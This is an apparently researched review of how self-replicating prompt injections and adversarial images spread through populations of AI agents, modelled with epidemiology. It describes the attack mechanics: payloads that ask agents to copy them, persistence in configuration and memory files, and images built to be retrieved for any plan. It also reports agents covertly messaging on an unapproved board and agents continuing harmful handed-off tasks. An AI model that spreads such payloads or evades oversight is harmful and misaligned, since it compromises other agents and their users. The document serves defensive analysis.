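# Containing contagion in populations of AI agents by quarantine, vaccination and network structure

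## How infection spreads among agents and what can stop it

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, usually with a memory, a set of tools and messages from other agents. Because agents read what other agents write, a harmful instruction that reaches one of them can spread to many, like a disease, and researchers describe this spread with the vocabulary and mathematics of epidemiology. The payload is the text, image or file that changes an agent's behaviour and gets the agent to pass it on. An agent that has the payload and acts on it is infected, while one that only stores it is a carrier. Some defences work on the whole population. Operators can clean or isolate infected agents, limit how often agents communicate, remove some of the links between them, or distribute cures and vaccines. How well these defences work depends on a few quantities that epidemiologists have studied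 for decades and that apply to agents with some adjustments.

### How a payload gets from one agent to the next

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish between them. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) opens with an example in which an AI system helping a user with a task comes across a website where an attacker has planted instructions. An ordinary injection usually harms only the agent that reads it. A self-replicating prompt also instructs the agent to repeat the whole text in its output. In a team of agents, that output is the next agent's input, so the next agent receives the same text, including the instruction to repeat it.

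In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of a self-replicating prompt, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed. They arranged agents in a line, with a document reader at the front, and compared the self-replicating prompt with a control that only told the first agent to say a command to the second. When agents saw only part of the message history, the control had trouble getting past two agents, while the self-replicating prompt kept spreading down the line. However, in data-theft attacks on longer lines with a fully shared history, the control did better by 8.48% on average, probably because the self-replicating prompt required each agent to copy it as well as do a complicated job.

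The links between agents can be unintended. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined how public test environments keep parallel runs apart. With the default settings of one coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, two supposedly separate containers shared a network, and a program in one could read a file from the other. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a case in which roughly 1,200 agents meant to have no contact exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. Ordinary documents can also carry infection. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that Microsoft Copilot for Word could copy hidden instructions from a source document into a new one, and from there into the next. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, and two attempts at a fix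 failed.

Memory lets a payload persist between contacts. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), an agent's chat history disappears after every session, but two files carry over. The agent can write to one, a memory file, and the content of the other is inserted into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. A payload that gets into either file can reach the agent again in the next session. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a payload that spreads from a file into one assistant's memory, then into a new file, and then into the memory of another person's assistant, although the assistants never exchange a message. In its main experiments, an outside service controlled by the attacker restored the payload's wording at each step. Without that service, the text degraded as agents summarised and paraphrased it.

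An infection can also die out if agents don't recall the payload. Lee and Tiwari simulated a small town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. The software retrieved three memories at a time for each agent, based on recency, relevance and importance, and a model rated importance from 1 to 10. Without further instruction, the model gave the payload 1.94 on average, and the infection died out after three turns. When one added line told the model to award a 10, the payload scored 10 every time and spread through a town of ten agents by turn 4.7, on average.

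### The susceptible-infected-susceptible model

In the simplest model that fits this behaviour, an agent is either susceptible or infected, and an infected agent that recovers becomes susceptible again. *Transient Dynamics of Epidemic Spreading and Its Mitigation on Large Networks* (2019) contrasts this with models in which recovery brings permanent immunity. Agents mostly fit the two-state model, because wiping an agent's memory does not stop it from reading the same payload again. The model does not distinguish carriers from infected agents.

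Suppose each agent has c contacts per round. The transmission rate β is the chance that a carrier passes the payload to a susceptible agent in one contact, and the recovery rate γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in one round. If a share i of the population is infected and everyone mixes at random, a round adds roughly cβi(1 − i) new infections and removes γi. An infection lasts 1/γ rounds on average, so one infected agent among susceptible ones infects

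R0 = cβ/γ

others. This is the reproduction number. Below 1, each infected agent fails to replace itself and the outbreak shrinks. Above 1 it grows, at first exponentially, until infected agents mostly meet other infected agents and the curve flattens at i = 1 − 1/R0. With three contacts per round and β and γ both at 0.2, R0 is 3 and the infection settles at two thirds of the population. The threshold depends on who contacts whom: in a design where agents chat in random pairs and only one partner can infect the other, the condition for the infection to die out becomes β ≤ 2γ.

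Estimates of R0 for agents vary widely. *AgentWorm* (2026) combined measured attack success rates, 40% for the model Kimi-K2.5 and 84% for Minimax-M2.5, with an assumed five contacts per cycle, which gives 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per cycle from each infected agent. If operators clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, infections last long enough to raise R0 to between 21 and 32, and even the Kimi population levels off with about 95% of agents infected. The projection also covers cleaning half of all infected agents per cycle. By the same formula, that would still leave about 37% of the Kimi agents and 58% of the Minimax agents infected. To get below the threshold for sustained spread, operators would have to clean two thirds of infected Kimi agents and about 81% of infected Minimax agents per cycle. These figures are calculated from single-step success rates, and no one has observed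 infection levelling off in such a population.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* counted actual transmissions in simulated populations of 30 assistants and got much lower values, 1.3 to 2.1 new infections for each agent infected early on. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but a clean assistant's reads reached an infected file only 18% to 55% of the time. The main limit on spread was therefore contact with infected files, which an assumption of five good contacts per cycle hides. Even so, the payload eventually reached 60–80% of the GPT-5.6 Luna assistants and 90–100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

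### What the network changes

Random mixing is a poor description of most agent systems, where an agent may talk to two colleagues or to two hundred. The topology, the pattern of who can send messages to whom, then enters the threshold. Draw up a table with a row and a column for every agent, and write 1 where two agents share a link and 0 elsewhere. This is the adjacency matrix A, and its largest eigenvalue λ is the spectral radius. Let p be the list of all agents' chances of infection in the current round, and let every link carry one contact per round. An agent's chance in the next round is at most 1 − γ times its present chance, plus β times the sum of its neighbours' chances. For the whole population,

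p(next) ≤ [(1 − γ)I + βA] p(now),

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the matrix in brackets again and again shrinks p to zero if its largest eigenvalue, 1 − γ + βλ, is below 1. That is the same as

β/γ < 1/λ.

In a ring of ten agents, each agent has two neighbours. Multiplying the adjacency matrix A by a list of ten ones gives 2 in every entry, so 2 is an eigenvalue. No eigenvalue can exceed the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so the spectral radius is 2 and the threshold, its reciprocal, is 0.5. If all ten agents can talk to each other, each has nine neighbours, the spectral radius is 9 and the threshold drops to about 0.11. With a recovery rate of 0.3, the ring withstands any payload with β below 0.15, while the complete network withstands only those with β below about 0.033. This protection requires removing 35 of the complete network's 45 links, so a message needs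 five steps to reach the agent on the opposite side of the ring.

The formula separates the payload, described by β/γ, from the network, described by 1/λ. Planners can therefore judge a restriction on movement by how much it lowers the spectral radius λ, as *Statistical Network Analysis* (2023) notes. An operator who removes links between agents can judge the change in the same way. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the result to a broad range of spreading models on networks with two-way links, where the topology matters only through λ.

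Hubs raise the spectral radius more than the average degree (the mean number of links per agent) would suggest. If one of ten agents is linked to all the others and there are no further links, the average degree is only 1.8, but the spectral radius is 3. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for how agents settle on shared words, which is a different process from the spread of a payload. In simulations using response patterns taken from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, a networked population was easier to overturn than a fully mixed one for most of the models.

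According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014), the threshold 1/λ is exact only in an approximation that ignores correlations between neighbours. In the full model it is a lower bound, so an infection below it dies out quickly, and one slightly above it may too. *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2016) cites the hub-and-spoke network as a known case where the true threshold is higher.

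### How many agents need a vaccine

A vaccine, for an agent, is a memory or instruction that it receives before exposure to make it resist the payload. Unlike a cure sample, a harmless item that displaces the payload in memory and passes between agents itself, a vaccine does not spread. Suppose a share v of the population is fully immune and everyone mixes at random. An infected agent that would have infected R0 others now wastes a share v of its attempts and infects R0(1 − v). This falls below 1 once

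v > 1 − 1/R0.

Past that point the population has herd immunity, which *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* describes as protection from a major outbreak even though some members are not immune. Real vaccines fail some of the time. If a vaccine blocks only a share E of the infections that would otherwise happen, the reproduction number becomes R0(1 − vE), and the coverage has to exceed

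(1 − 1/R0)/E.

When R0 = 3, two thirds of the agents must receive a perfect vaccine to stop the spread. With an efficacy E of 0.9, the required coverage is 0.667/0.9, or about 74%. Required coverage rises as E falls, and it exceeds 100% when E is below 1 − 1/R0. If R0 is 3 and the vaccine blocks only 60% of infections, vaccinating every agent won't stop the spread, because each infected agent still infects 1.2 others on average. *A Mathematical Model of COVID-19 with Vaccination and Treatment* reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which high coverage may fail to end the disease if efficacy is low and R0 is far above 1.

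The required coverage depends heavily on R0. With the early R0 values in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a perfect vaccine would need to reach between 23% and 52% of agents. The *AgentWorm* projection implies 95% to 97%, and a vaccine with E = 0.9 would fall short even if every agent received it. Neither range is a very reliable target, because the formula assumes that all agents are alike. In the 30-assistant simulations, 53% of infected agents infected nobody and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions, so it matters a good deal which agents an operator vaccinates.

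### Which quantity each defence changes

Every population-level defence changes one or more terms of R0 = cβ/γ, or the spectral radius, which replaces c on a network. The table uses the earlier example, with three contacts per round and β and γ both equal to 0.2, and shows how much each quantity would have to change on its own to reduce R0 from 3 to 1.

| Defence | What it changes | Value at which R0 = 1 |
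|---|---|---|
| Cleaning memories, resetting agents, cure samples | Recovery rate γ | 0.6 instead of 0.2 |
| Limits on how often agents exchange messages | Contacts c | 1 per round instead of 3 |
| Vaccines and warnings for every agent | Susceptibility, and through it β | 0.067 instead of 0.2 |
| Quarantine and permanent removal of links | Spectral radius λ | 1 instead of 3 |

The last row is a severe requirement, because a network with a spectral radius of 1 consists of isolated pairs, which can hardly work as a team. Combining defences requires less of each one because their effects multiply. Halving the contacts and doubling the recovery rate lowers R0 from 3 to 0.75.

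Wu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of recovery. An agent may notice that it is on a harmful course and correct itself, or an operator may reset or quarantine it. They model both the same way because either one ends the infection, but only self-correction is evidence about the agent's own resistance.

### Dying out, staying small and never starting

A claim that a defence "stops" an outbreak may mean only that the infection eventually dies out. This happens in any finite population where agents can recover, whatever R0 is, because sooner or later every agent will happen to be clear at the same time, leaving nothing to spread. Azizan Ruhi and colleagues show that below the spectral threshold, the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Above the threshold, it can be extremely long. If ten agents all carry the payload and each has a 5% chance of losing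 it per round, the chance that all ten lose it in the same round is about one in ten trillion. The infection can also die out more gradually, over several rounds, but this too becomes rare as the population grows. An outbreak that dies out may already have reached every agent, so the current infection rate (the share of agents infected now) can be zero when the cumulative infection rate (the share infected at least once so far) is 100%.

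Even after an infection dies out among the agents, it can return if the payload survives somewhere outside them. In one of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections. Wiping the agents' memories would not have ended that outbreak, because the next agent to open the file would have restarted it.

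The stronger claim that an outbreak stays small does require R0 below 1. One infected agent leads to R0 further infections, those lead to R0² more, and so on, for an expected total of 1/(1 − R0) agents, including the first. Wu and colleagues give the general version for populations that mix several models. The expected total is 2 agents at R0 = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so a defence that only just brings R0 below 1 still allows sizeable outbreaks. These totals are averages for one starting infection, and a single outbreak can be several times larger.

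Neither herd immunity nor any threshold can guarantee that no agent is ever infected, because that would require every exposure to fail. In the main experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the first poisoned file infected at least one assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. A payload can also arise without an attacker, because an agent may find a harmful shortcut by itself. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of this, a population that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of producing at least one case. Agents that behave well on ordinary work may still continue a harmful task that is handed to them. Wu and colleagues gave four model set-ups 20 tasks each and recorded harmful actions in 0% to 5% of them. When the agents instead resumed a half-finished harmful task, written for the test by a modified Qwen-27B model, the figure was 40% to 95%. The test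 covered a single handover and did not check whether those agents would have infected others. But a few infected agents can be enough to carry out an attack. The data thefts that Lee and Tiwari staged needed only three: one to read the poisoned document, one to fetch the records and one to send them out.

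## An adversarial image in paired chats and the condition for recovery

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that a single altered picture could spread through almost an entire simulated population of agents. They also derived a condition under which any such outbreak must fade, but left open how to build a practical defence that meets it. Their agents ran mainly on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that accepts text and images and is far weaker than current models.

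### How the paired chats work

In each round, the software randomly splits the population into equal numbers of questioners and answerers and pairs them. Each agent has a role description with a name, a personality and a hobby, a text history of its last three exchanges, and an album of ten images. The questioner writes a short plan for the picture it wants to discuss. A retrieval program then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to find the image in the questioner's album that best matches the plan. The questioner writes a question about that image and sends both to the answerer, which replies. Both agents save the exchange in their text histories, but only the answerer saves the image.

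The album is a first-in-first-out queue. When it is full, each new image pushes out the oldest one, however useful the old one was.

The payload is an image that looks ordinary to people. The retrieval program selects it for almost any plan, and an agent that sees the image produces a harmful sentence chosen by the attacker, as either a question or an answer. Since the questioner sends the image along, the answerer stores a copy and will probably retrieve it the next time it asks the questions. The attacker has to plant the image only once, but needs to know which model and retrieval program the agents use.

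### Deriving the condition

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image (in the earlier formula for R0, c stood for contacts). The transmission rate β now applies to each chat in which a carrier questions a clean agent, and γ is still the recovery rate per round.

A pair produces a new carrier only if the questioner has the image, the answerer doesn't, and the transfer succeeds. The chance of this is c × (1 − c) × β. A population of N agents forms N/2 pairs, so a round creates (N/2)βc(1 − c) new carriers on average. Dividing by N turns this into a share of the population, βc(1 − c)/2. Over the same round, a share γc loses the image. Random fluctuations largely cancel out in a large population, and if time runs continuously instead of in rounds, the result is

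dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

Taking c outside the brackets makes the two possible outcomes visible:

dc/dt = c[(β/2 − γ) − βc/2].

If β is greater than 2γ, the square bracket is positive while carriers are rare, so their share grows. Growth slows as c rises and stops when the bracket reaches zero, at

c = 1 − 2γ/β.

The population ends up at this plateau from any starting point, including one above it. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the plateau is 75% carriers. Gu and colleagues also define α as the chance that a carrier acts on the image in a given round. If α is 0.95, about 71% of agents are infected at the plateau. They simulated 16,384 agents with preset rates, and the curves matched the formula. This confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence that the rates stay constant when the agents are language models.

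If β ≤ 2γ, the bracket is negative for any c above zero, and the image disappears from the population. This is the general threshold for R0 applied to paired chats. An agent asks the questions in half of all rounds, so it averages half an infectious contact per round, and R0 = β/(2γ). The factor of 2 comes from the one-way design. If answerers could also infect questioners, the condition would be β ≤ γ, and a defence would need twice the recovery rate.

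A defence that only just meets the condition works very slowly. Suppose half of all agents carry the image and β is 0.2. The share of carriers then takes 980 rounds to fall to 1% if γ is 0.1, which is exactly on the threshold, but only about 35 rounds if γ is 0.2.

The rate α doesn't appear in the equation for c, so in this model a filter that suppresses harmful sentences but lets the image through reduces the number of infected agents without changing the number of carriers. Something similar happened in three runs with fainter alterations to the image, where measured infection rose slowly, collapsed or stayed low. The image still spread between agents at a high rate, but the scoring counted only exact matches to the attacker's sentence, and the agents' wording had changed. Many of those outputs were still harmful. The opposite can occur with text payloads. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro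 assistants adopted the attacker's goal in 98% of cases but the full payload in only 71%, because they often reworded the instruction to spread it.

### Why a larger population gains little time

While carriers are rare, their share grows roughly as e raised to the power (β/2 − γ)t, where t is the number of rounds. An outbreak that starts with one agent starts at a share of 1/N. To reach half the population, say, that share has to multiply by N/2, and the time that exponential growth needs for this is proportional to the logarithm of N. The full solution gives

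T = [2/(β − 2γ)] × (ln N + k),

where k depends on the target share and the two rates but not on the size of the population.

In the worst case, with β = 1 and γ = 0, going from a million agents to a billion adds 2 × ln 1,000, or about 14 rounds. The continuous equation slightly overstates the speed. In whole rounds, the number of carriers can grow by at most half per round on average, so the extra time is about 17 rounds. Either way, an operator who needs 20 rounds to notice an outbreak can't rely on population size for protection.

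### What the simulations found

The main experiments used 256 agents, one of which started with the image in its album. Gu and colleagues tested four versions of the image, two with changes only along the border and two with slight changes to every pixel, and averaged the results over five harmful sentences. They also compared short, uniform chats with longer, more varied ones in which agents played their roles more fully. By round 16, between 81% and 91% of agents were producing the harmful sentence. By round 24, the current infection rate was 98% to 99%, and the cumulative rate was above 99.5%, or all but about one agent. The longer chats slowed the spread by only a round or two.

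Ordinary attacks did much worse in the same environment. Neither an image with visible written instructions nor a text instruction planted in an agent's chat history infected any agents. Attacking one agent per round with a non-spreading image could reach at most 32 of the 256 agents in 32 rounds. The text result applies only to this set-up and these models, since self-replicating text did spread among the GPT-4o agents Lee and Tiwari tested.

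The best-known result is the run with about one million agents, which took eight high-end graphics processors nearly a month. Almost all the agents were infected by about round 31. The description of the experiment says that 1,024 agents were infected at the start, a number chosen to reduce computation, although the caption of the paper's opening figure describes only one. Smaller runs with 16,384 and 131,072 agents started from the same share, one agent in 1,024, and all three populations had current infection rates of 95% to 96% at round 22. This agreement supports the claim that the spread depends on the share of agents infected at the start rather than their absolute number. By the formula, starting from one agent would add roughly 14 to 17 rounds to the million-agent run, but these runs didn't test that directly. Gu and colleagues did compare 256 with 1,024 agents, starting from one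 carrier each time, and found the expected delay in the larger group.

Mixing models did not stop the spread. In one experiment, half of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, another open model of similar size, and almost all agents of both kinds were infected by the end. However, Gu and colleagues had built the image to work on both models, so the result applies to an attacker who knows every model in the population. A mixture that includes a model unknown to the attacker might resist the spread better. Randomly resizing, flipping and compressing the images didn't stop the outbreak either, although the current infection rate fluctuated once it had reached about 90%. The attacker had again prepared for the defense, and had altered the image more than in the main experiments.

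Two other groups have repeated the attack without a defence, using LLaVA-1.5 and 128 agents. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents the first defence built on this model, reports that the share of agents infected at one time peaked at 99% to 100%. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) started with four infected agents and reports that every agent became infected at least once. It also writes the model as a round-by-round formula with the same factor of 2. The attack is reproducible, but both groups copied the original environment, with its random pairs and ten-image albums, so their results are little evidence about agents that work in other ways. More recent evidence for spread through memory comes from text payloads such as the one in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which also reached 77% to 97% of assistants running Kimi-K2.6.

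### Shorter memories as a defence

An agent recovers in these chats only when the image drops out of its album, so a shorter album should raise γ. Gu and colleagues say this but give no formula. The following estimate is not theirs, but it uses only the rules of their simulation.

An agent answers in about half of all rounds and receives one image each time. A copy at the back of an album of B images is gone once B more have arrived, which takes about 2B rounds. That makes γ roughly 1/(2B), and the condition β ≤ 2γ becomes

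β ≤ 1/B.

If albums hold ten images, the outbreak fades only if a carrier passes the adversarial image on in at most one in ten of the chats where it asks the questions. The attacker designs the image to make this rate, β, close to 1. At β = 1, only an album that holds a single image would meet the condition, and an agent with such an album loses each image as soon as it receives the next.

If the retrieval program picked images at random, it would choose any given one with probability 1/B, which is the threshold in this condition. An ordinary image therefore replaces itself about once before it disappears, and an image that the program selects more often than average will spread. A shorter album limits the size of this advantage, since R0 = βB and β can't exceed 1, but doesn't remove it.

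Gu and colleagues tested albums of different sizes with 256 agents. The table compares their measurements with the estimated threshold and the plateau that the constant-rate equation predicts for β = 1. Each range covers the results for the four versions of the image.

| Images in album (B) | Highest β at which the outbreak fades | Predicted plateau at β = 1 | Measured current infection at round 16 | Round when current infection first reached 90% |
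|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 44–56% | 23.0–23.8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 75% | 72–80% | 18.2–19.0 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 83% | 86–90% | 16.2–18.0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 90% | 78–90% | 16.6–18.4 |

With two-image albums, infection passed 90% by about round 23, though the prediction was a plateau near 50%. The results at round 16 seem to confirm that prediction, but infection was still rising. Cutting the album, which is an agent's visual memory, from ten images to two delayed the 90% level by only five or six rounds. In the main experiments, which used ten images, infection also went well past the predicted 90%.

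The likely reason is that γ falls as infection rises instead of staying constant. A carrier that answers another carrier receives a fresh copy, which goes to the back of the queue and drops out only after B more images arrive. This rarely happens when few agents carry the image, so the estimate of 1/(2B) is reasonable then. But when 90% of agents carry it and nearly every transfer succeeds, a carrier with a two-image album loses it only after receiving two clean images in a row, which has about a 1% chance of happening.

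A corrected plateau follows from the same reasoning. Once the population has settled, each image that an agent receives is the payload with a chance of βc, and the agent is clean only if its last B images were all clean. So

c = 1 − (1 − βc)^B.

For B = 2 and β = 0.8, this gives a plateau of about 94%, while the constant-rate equation gives 38%. At β = 1, the corrected plateau is 100% for any album with more than one image. The threshold doesn't change, because for β ≤ 1/B the only solution is c = 0. The constant-rate equation can therefore show whether an outbreak will fade, but it may greatly underestimate how many agents carry the payload if it persists.

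Short albums offer some protection at the beginning. With two images and β = 1, a single planted copy has a one in four chance of disappearing before it infects anyone, because the agent may answer twice before it first asks. With ten images, the chance is about one in a thousand. An attacker can offset the protection of short albums by planting the image in several of them.

Increasing the text history from three exchanges to 15 did not substantially change the spread, which makes sense because the payload travels through the album. A limit on memory has to apply to the store that holds the payload, and an agent with documents, notes and a chat history may have several such stores. The queue also discards harmless images at the same rate as harmful ones. Gu and colleagues did not measure how well their agents performed any useful task, so their results do not show how much a shorter memory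 would hurt performance. Their agents only chatted about pictures, and an agent that needs earlier findings to finish a job would presumably lose more.

To apply β ≤ 2γ to a working system, an operator would need to measure both rates in that system. Wu and colleagues, who studied harmful tasks handed from one agent to another, list contact rates, recovery rates and R0 among the quantities that still require experiments on monitored groups of agents. The album results suggest that such experiments should measure recovery at several levels of infection, because a rate measured when carriers are rare may greatly overstate recovery when they are common.

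## Cleaning infected agents and limiting their contacts

In the paired chats, agents recovered without help because new images pushed the payload out of the album. A payload saved in a file stays until someone removes it, so the recovery rate γ depends on how fast operators find and clean infected agents. *AgentWorm* is the most detailed attempt to calculate how fast they would have to do this.

### Why a restart doesn't remove the payload

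OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running personal agents, stores each agent's personality, working rules and memories in text files. It copies the main files into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a payload in these files survives a restart, as in *Mind Viruses*.

*AgentWorm* tests a self-spreading instruction that gets an OpenClaw agent to save it in its own configuration file and pass it on to other agents. In all 90 trials, the instruction was still in the file after five restarts. Agents followed it after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the infection had arrived. No agent removed the instruction by itself, so the recovery rate in this system would be zero without operators.

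A payload can also hide outside the configuration file. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, analysed the source code of three agent frameworks, whose names they withhold, and found 31 files or stored records that an agent can write to and that later reach the model. Each framework had between 8 and 12. Some hold task lists that the agent rereads on every "heartbeat", a timer that wakes it to look for work, so a payload there can reach the model again without a restart. To clean such an agent reliably, an operator would have to restore all of these files and records to trusted versions.

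### Checking the projection

*AgentWorm* projects the spread through 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. Each infected agent contacts k others per cycle, and each contact succeeds at the attack success rate (ASR) measured in the experiments, which replaces β. Operators clean a share γ of infected agents per cycle. With k = 5, this gives the figures mentioned earlier: 2.0 new infections per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models tested, and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant.

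Dividing these numbers by γ = 0.05 would give an R0 of 40 and 84. The published range is 21 to 32 because the projection first converts the per-cycle figures into continuous rates:

β_c = ln(1 + k × ASR)

γ_c = −ln(1 − γ)

R0 = β_c/γ_c.

If each infected Kimi agent infects two others within a cycle, the number of infections triples, which corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10 per cycle. If 95% of infections survive the cleaning, the corresponding recovery rate is −ln 0.95, or 0.051 per cycle. The growth rate is therefore 21.4 times the recovery rate.

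The conversion is correct for the early phase of an outbreak, but it contains an assumption about timing. R0 falls below 1 when

(1 + k × ASR)(1 − γ) < 1.

Infections multiply first, and the cleaning then removes a share γ of all of them, including those that began in the same cycle. If operators instead work from a list of infected agents drawn up at the start of the cycle, infections multiply by 1 + k × ASR − γ, which stays above 1 for any γ as long as each agent infects more than one other per cycle. Even if operators clean every agent on the list, each Kimi agent has already infected two more.

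The formula predicts the level at which infection settles less accurately. With γ = 0.50, it predicts that infection will settle at 58% of Minimax agents. But if operators clean half of all infected agents at the end of each cycle, no more than half of the population can be infected right after cleaning. The 58% figure only makes sense if cleaning goes on throughout the cycle.

*AgentWorm* also labels k × ASR as "R0" on its graphs, but this value can overstate or understate how well the infection spreads. It is 2.0 for Kimi agents, yet the outbreak among them dies out if operators clean 70% of infected agents per cycle. With one contact per cycle and the average attack success rate of 63%, the value is only 0.63, but the infection still spreads if operators clean 5% per cycle, because the actual R0 is 9.5.

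### Can cleaning alone stop the spread?

*AgentWorm*'s formula gives an R0 below 1 once cleaning is fast enough. It therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion, drawn from scenarios with γ = 0.05 and γ = 0.50, that cleanup frequency alone cannot prevent ecosystem-scale compromise. The table applies the formula to faster cleaning, fewer contacts and both together.

| Contacts per cycle (k) | Share cleaned per cycle (γ) | R0, Kimi-K2.5 | R0, Minimax-M2.5 |
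|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 85% | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 5% | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Whether anyone could clean agents that fast depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection doesn't specify. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report in *Form Without Function* that OpenClaw's heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default. If one cycle equals one heartbeat, the average infection would have to end within about 27 minutes among Kimi agents and 18 minutes among Minimax agents. People who check their agents now and then won't manage this, so the conclusion is reasonable for human oversight. Automated cleaning might still be fast enough if the software can recognise infected agents.

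Limiting contacts alone would not be practical either. If operators clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, the outbreak stops only if each Kimi agent makes at most about one contact every eight cycles, or each Minimax agent one every 16. Combining the two measures is much easier. With two contacts per cycle, operators need to clean 44% of infected Kimi agents or 63% of infected Minimax agents. With one contact, 29% and 46% are enough. The published graphs include one such case, in which the outbreak dies out with one contact per cycle, 50% cleaning and the average success rate.

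All these thresholds depend on the measured success rates, which could be too low or too high for this purpose. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the payload, ran its harmful command after a restart and passed the payload on, but the payload can spread even if the agent never runs the command. Kimi agents passed the payload on in 55% of trials but met all three conditions in only 40%. Using the higher figure raises the cleaning threshold at five contacts from 67% to 73%. The rates could also be too high, because each trial allowed up to three attempts, each with up to eight conversational turns. On the first attempt alone, the success rate was 22% for Kimi and 62% for Minimax, which would lower the thresholds to 52% and 76%. *AgentWorm* also predicts slower spread outside the laboratory, because other messages would distract agents from the payload and people might notice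 it.

### What running agents showed

The plateaus and R0 values above are projections. The measurements come from 2,250 trials with Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Nemotron-3-Super-120B and Kimi-K2.5, and from 90 chains of up to five transmissions. When agents had to write out the payload, the wording grew vaguer and the chains averaged 3.0 transmissions. When they passed on a link or recommended an infected add-on, the content stayed the same, and the chains averaged 4.1 transmissions for links and 4.8 for add-ons. The projections don't account for this and use one constant success rate for each model.

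*AgentWorm* also tested defences on running agents, using all of the models except Nemotron. Security rules written into the agents' files reduced the average attack success rate from 65% to 37% at best. At five contacts per cycle, that would lower the share that operators must clean from 76% to 65%. The rules often failed because the agent found both the rule and the payload in its own files, gave them equal authority, and followed whichever gave more specific instructions.

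OpenClaw has two built-in controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. Execution restrictions limit or disable the commands an agent can run on its computer. Sandbox isolation runs all of the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any changes to files there when the session ends.

| Control | Agent saved the payload | Agent ran the harmful command | Agent passed the payload on |
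|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Execution restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox isolation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With execution restrictions, overall success was also 0%, because the harmful command never ran. But the payload kept spreading at nearly the same rate, so an operator who monitors only for harmful commands could miss the outbreak. Sandbox isolation stopped the payload at the first step in every combination of model, payload and route of infection.

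That result follows almost directly from how the sandbox works, since a payload that needs a permanent file can't survive in a sandbox that keeps none. The result may not hold for payloads that pass straight from one message to the next. When Zha and Wang disabled file writing in one framework, the payload no longer persisted, but agents could still pass it on. Their tests used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, both older models. The sandbox experiment checked for spread in a new channel after the original exchange, so it probably wouldn't have counted an agent that forwarded the payload immediately.

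*AgentWorm* did not measure how well sandboxed agents do their ordinary work. An agent that keeps useful notes in files would presumably lose those too, unless the operator made an exception. Very few operators seem to restrict execution or use the sandbox. Of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, three restricted execution and none enabled the sandbox, though private installations may differ from these published ones. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands by hand, and relaxed the setting.

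Zha and Wang propose a narrower defence that lets agents keep permanent files. The software labels everything that comes from an untrusted source and everything an agent writes after reading it. An agent can't load a labelled file into its context while it has permission to take risky actions, such as messaging other agents or changing its memory. If it has to read something untrusted, such as a web page, it loses those permissions until a separate process clears it. The core configuration files are locked.

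They prove that no payload can then complete the sequence of being saved, reread and acted on. The proof assumes that the software checks every relevant read, that labels never get lost, and that the restrictions always apply. Under those assumptions the result is close to a restatement of the rules, and the practical difficulty is making the assumptions hold. The defence blocked every attack they tried in one framework, reportedly without disrupting legitimate work, but they have not published the delay it adds. That delay could be long in a team of agents. If messages from other agents count as untrusted, an agent that reads one can't answer it until something clears the label.

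### Rate limits and the virus throttle

Operators can cut off an agent they suspect is infected, or they can limit how fast every agent makes new contacts, which doesn't require identifying the infected ones. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) describes such a limit for computer networks. An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, while a healthy machine makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. The throttle therefore limits only the rate of connections to new machines. *Implementing and Testing a Virus Throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) tested it on a real worm, Nimda-D, and the throttle stopped the spread in under a second. Williamson also designed a version for email, where a virus sends messages much faster than a person does, and to different addresses.

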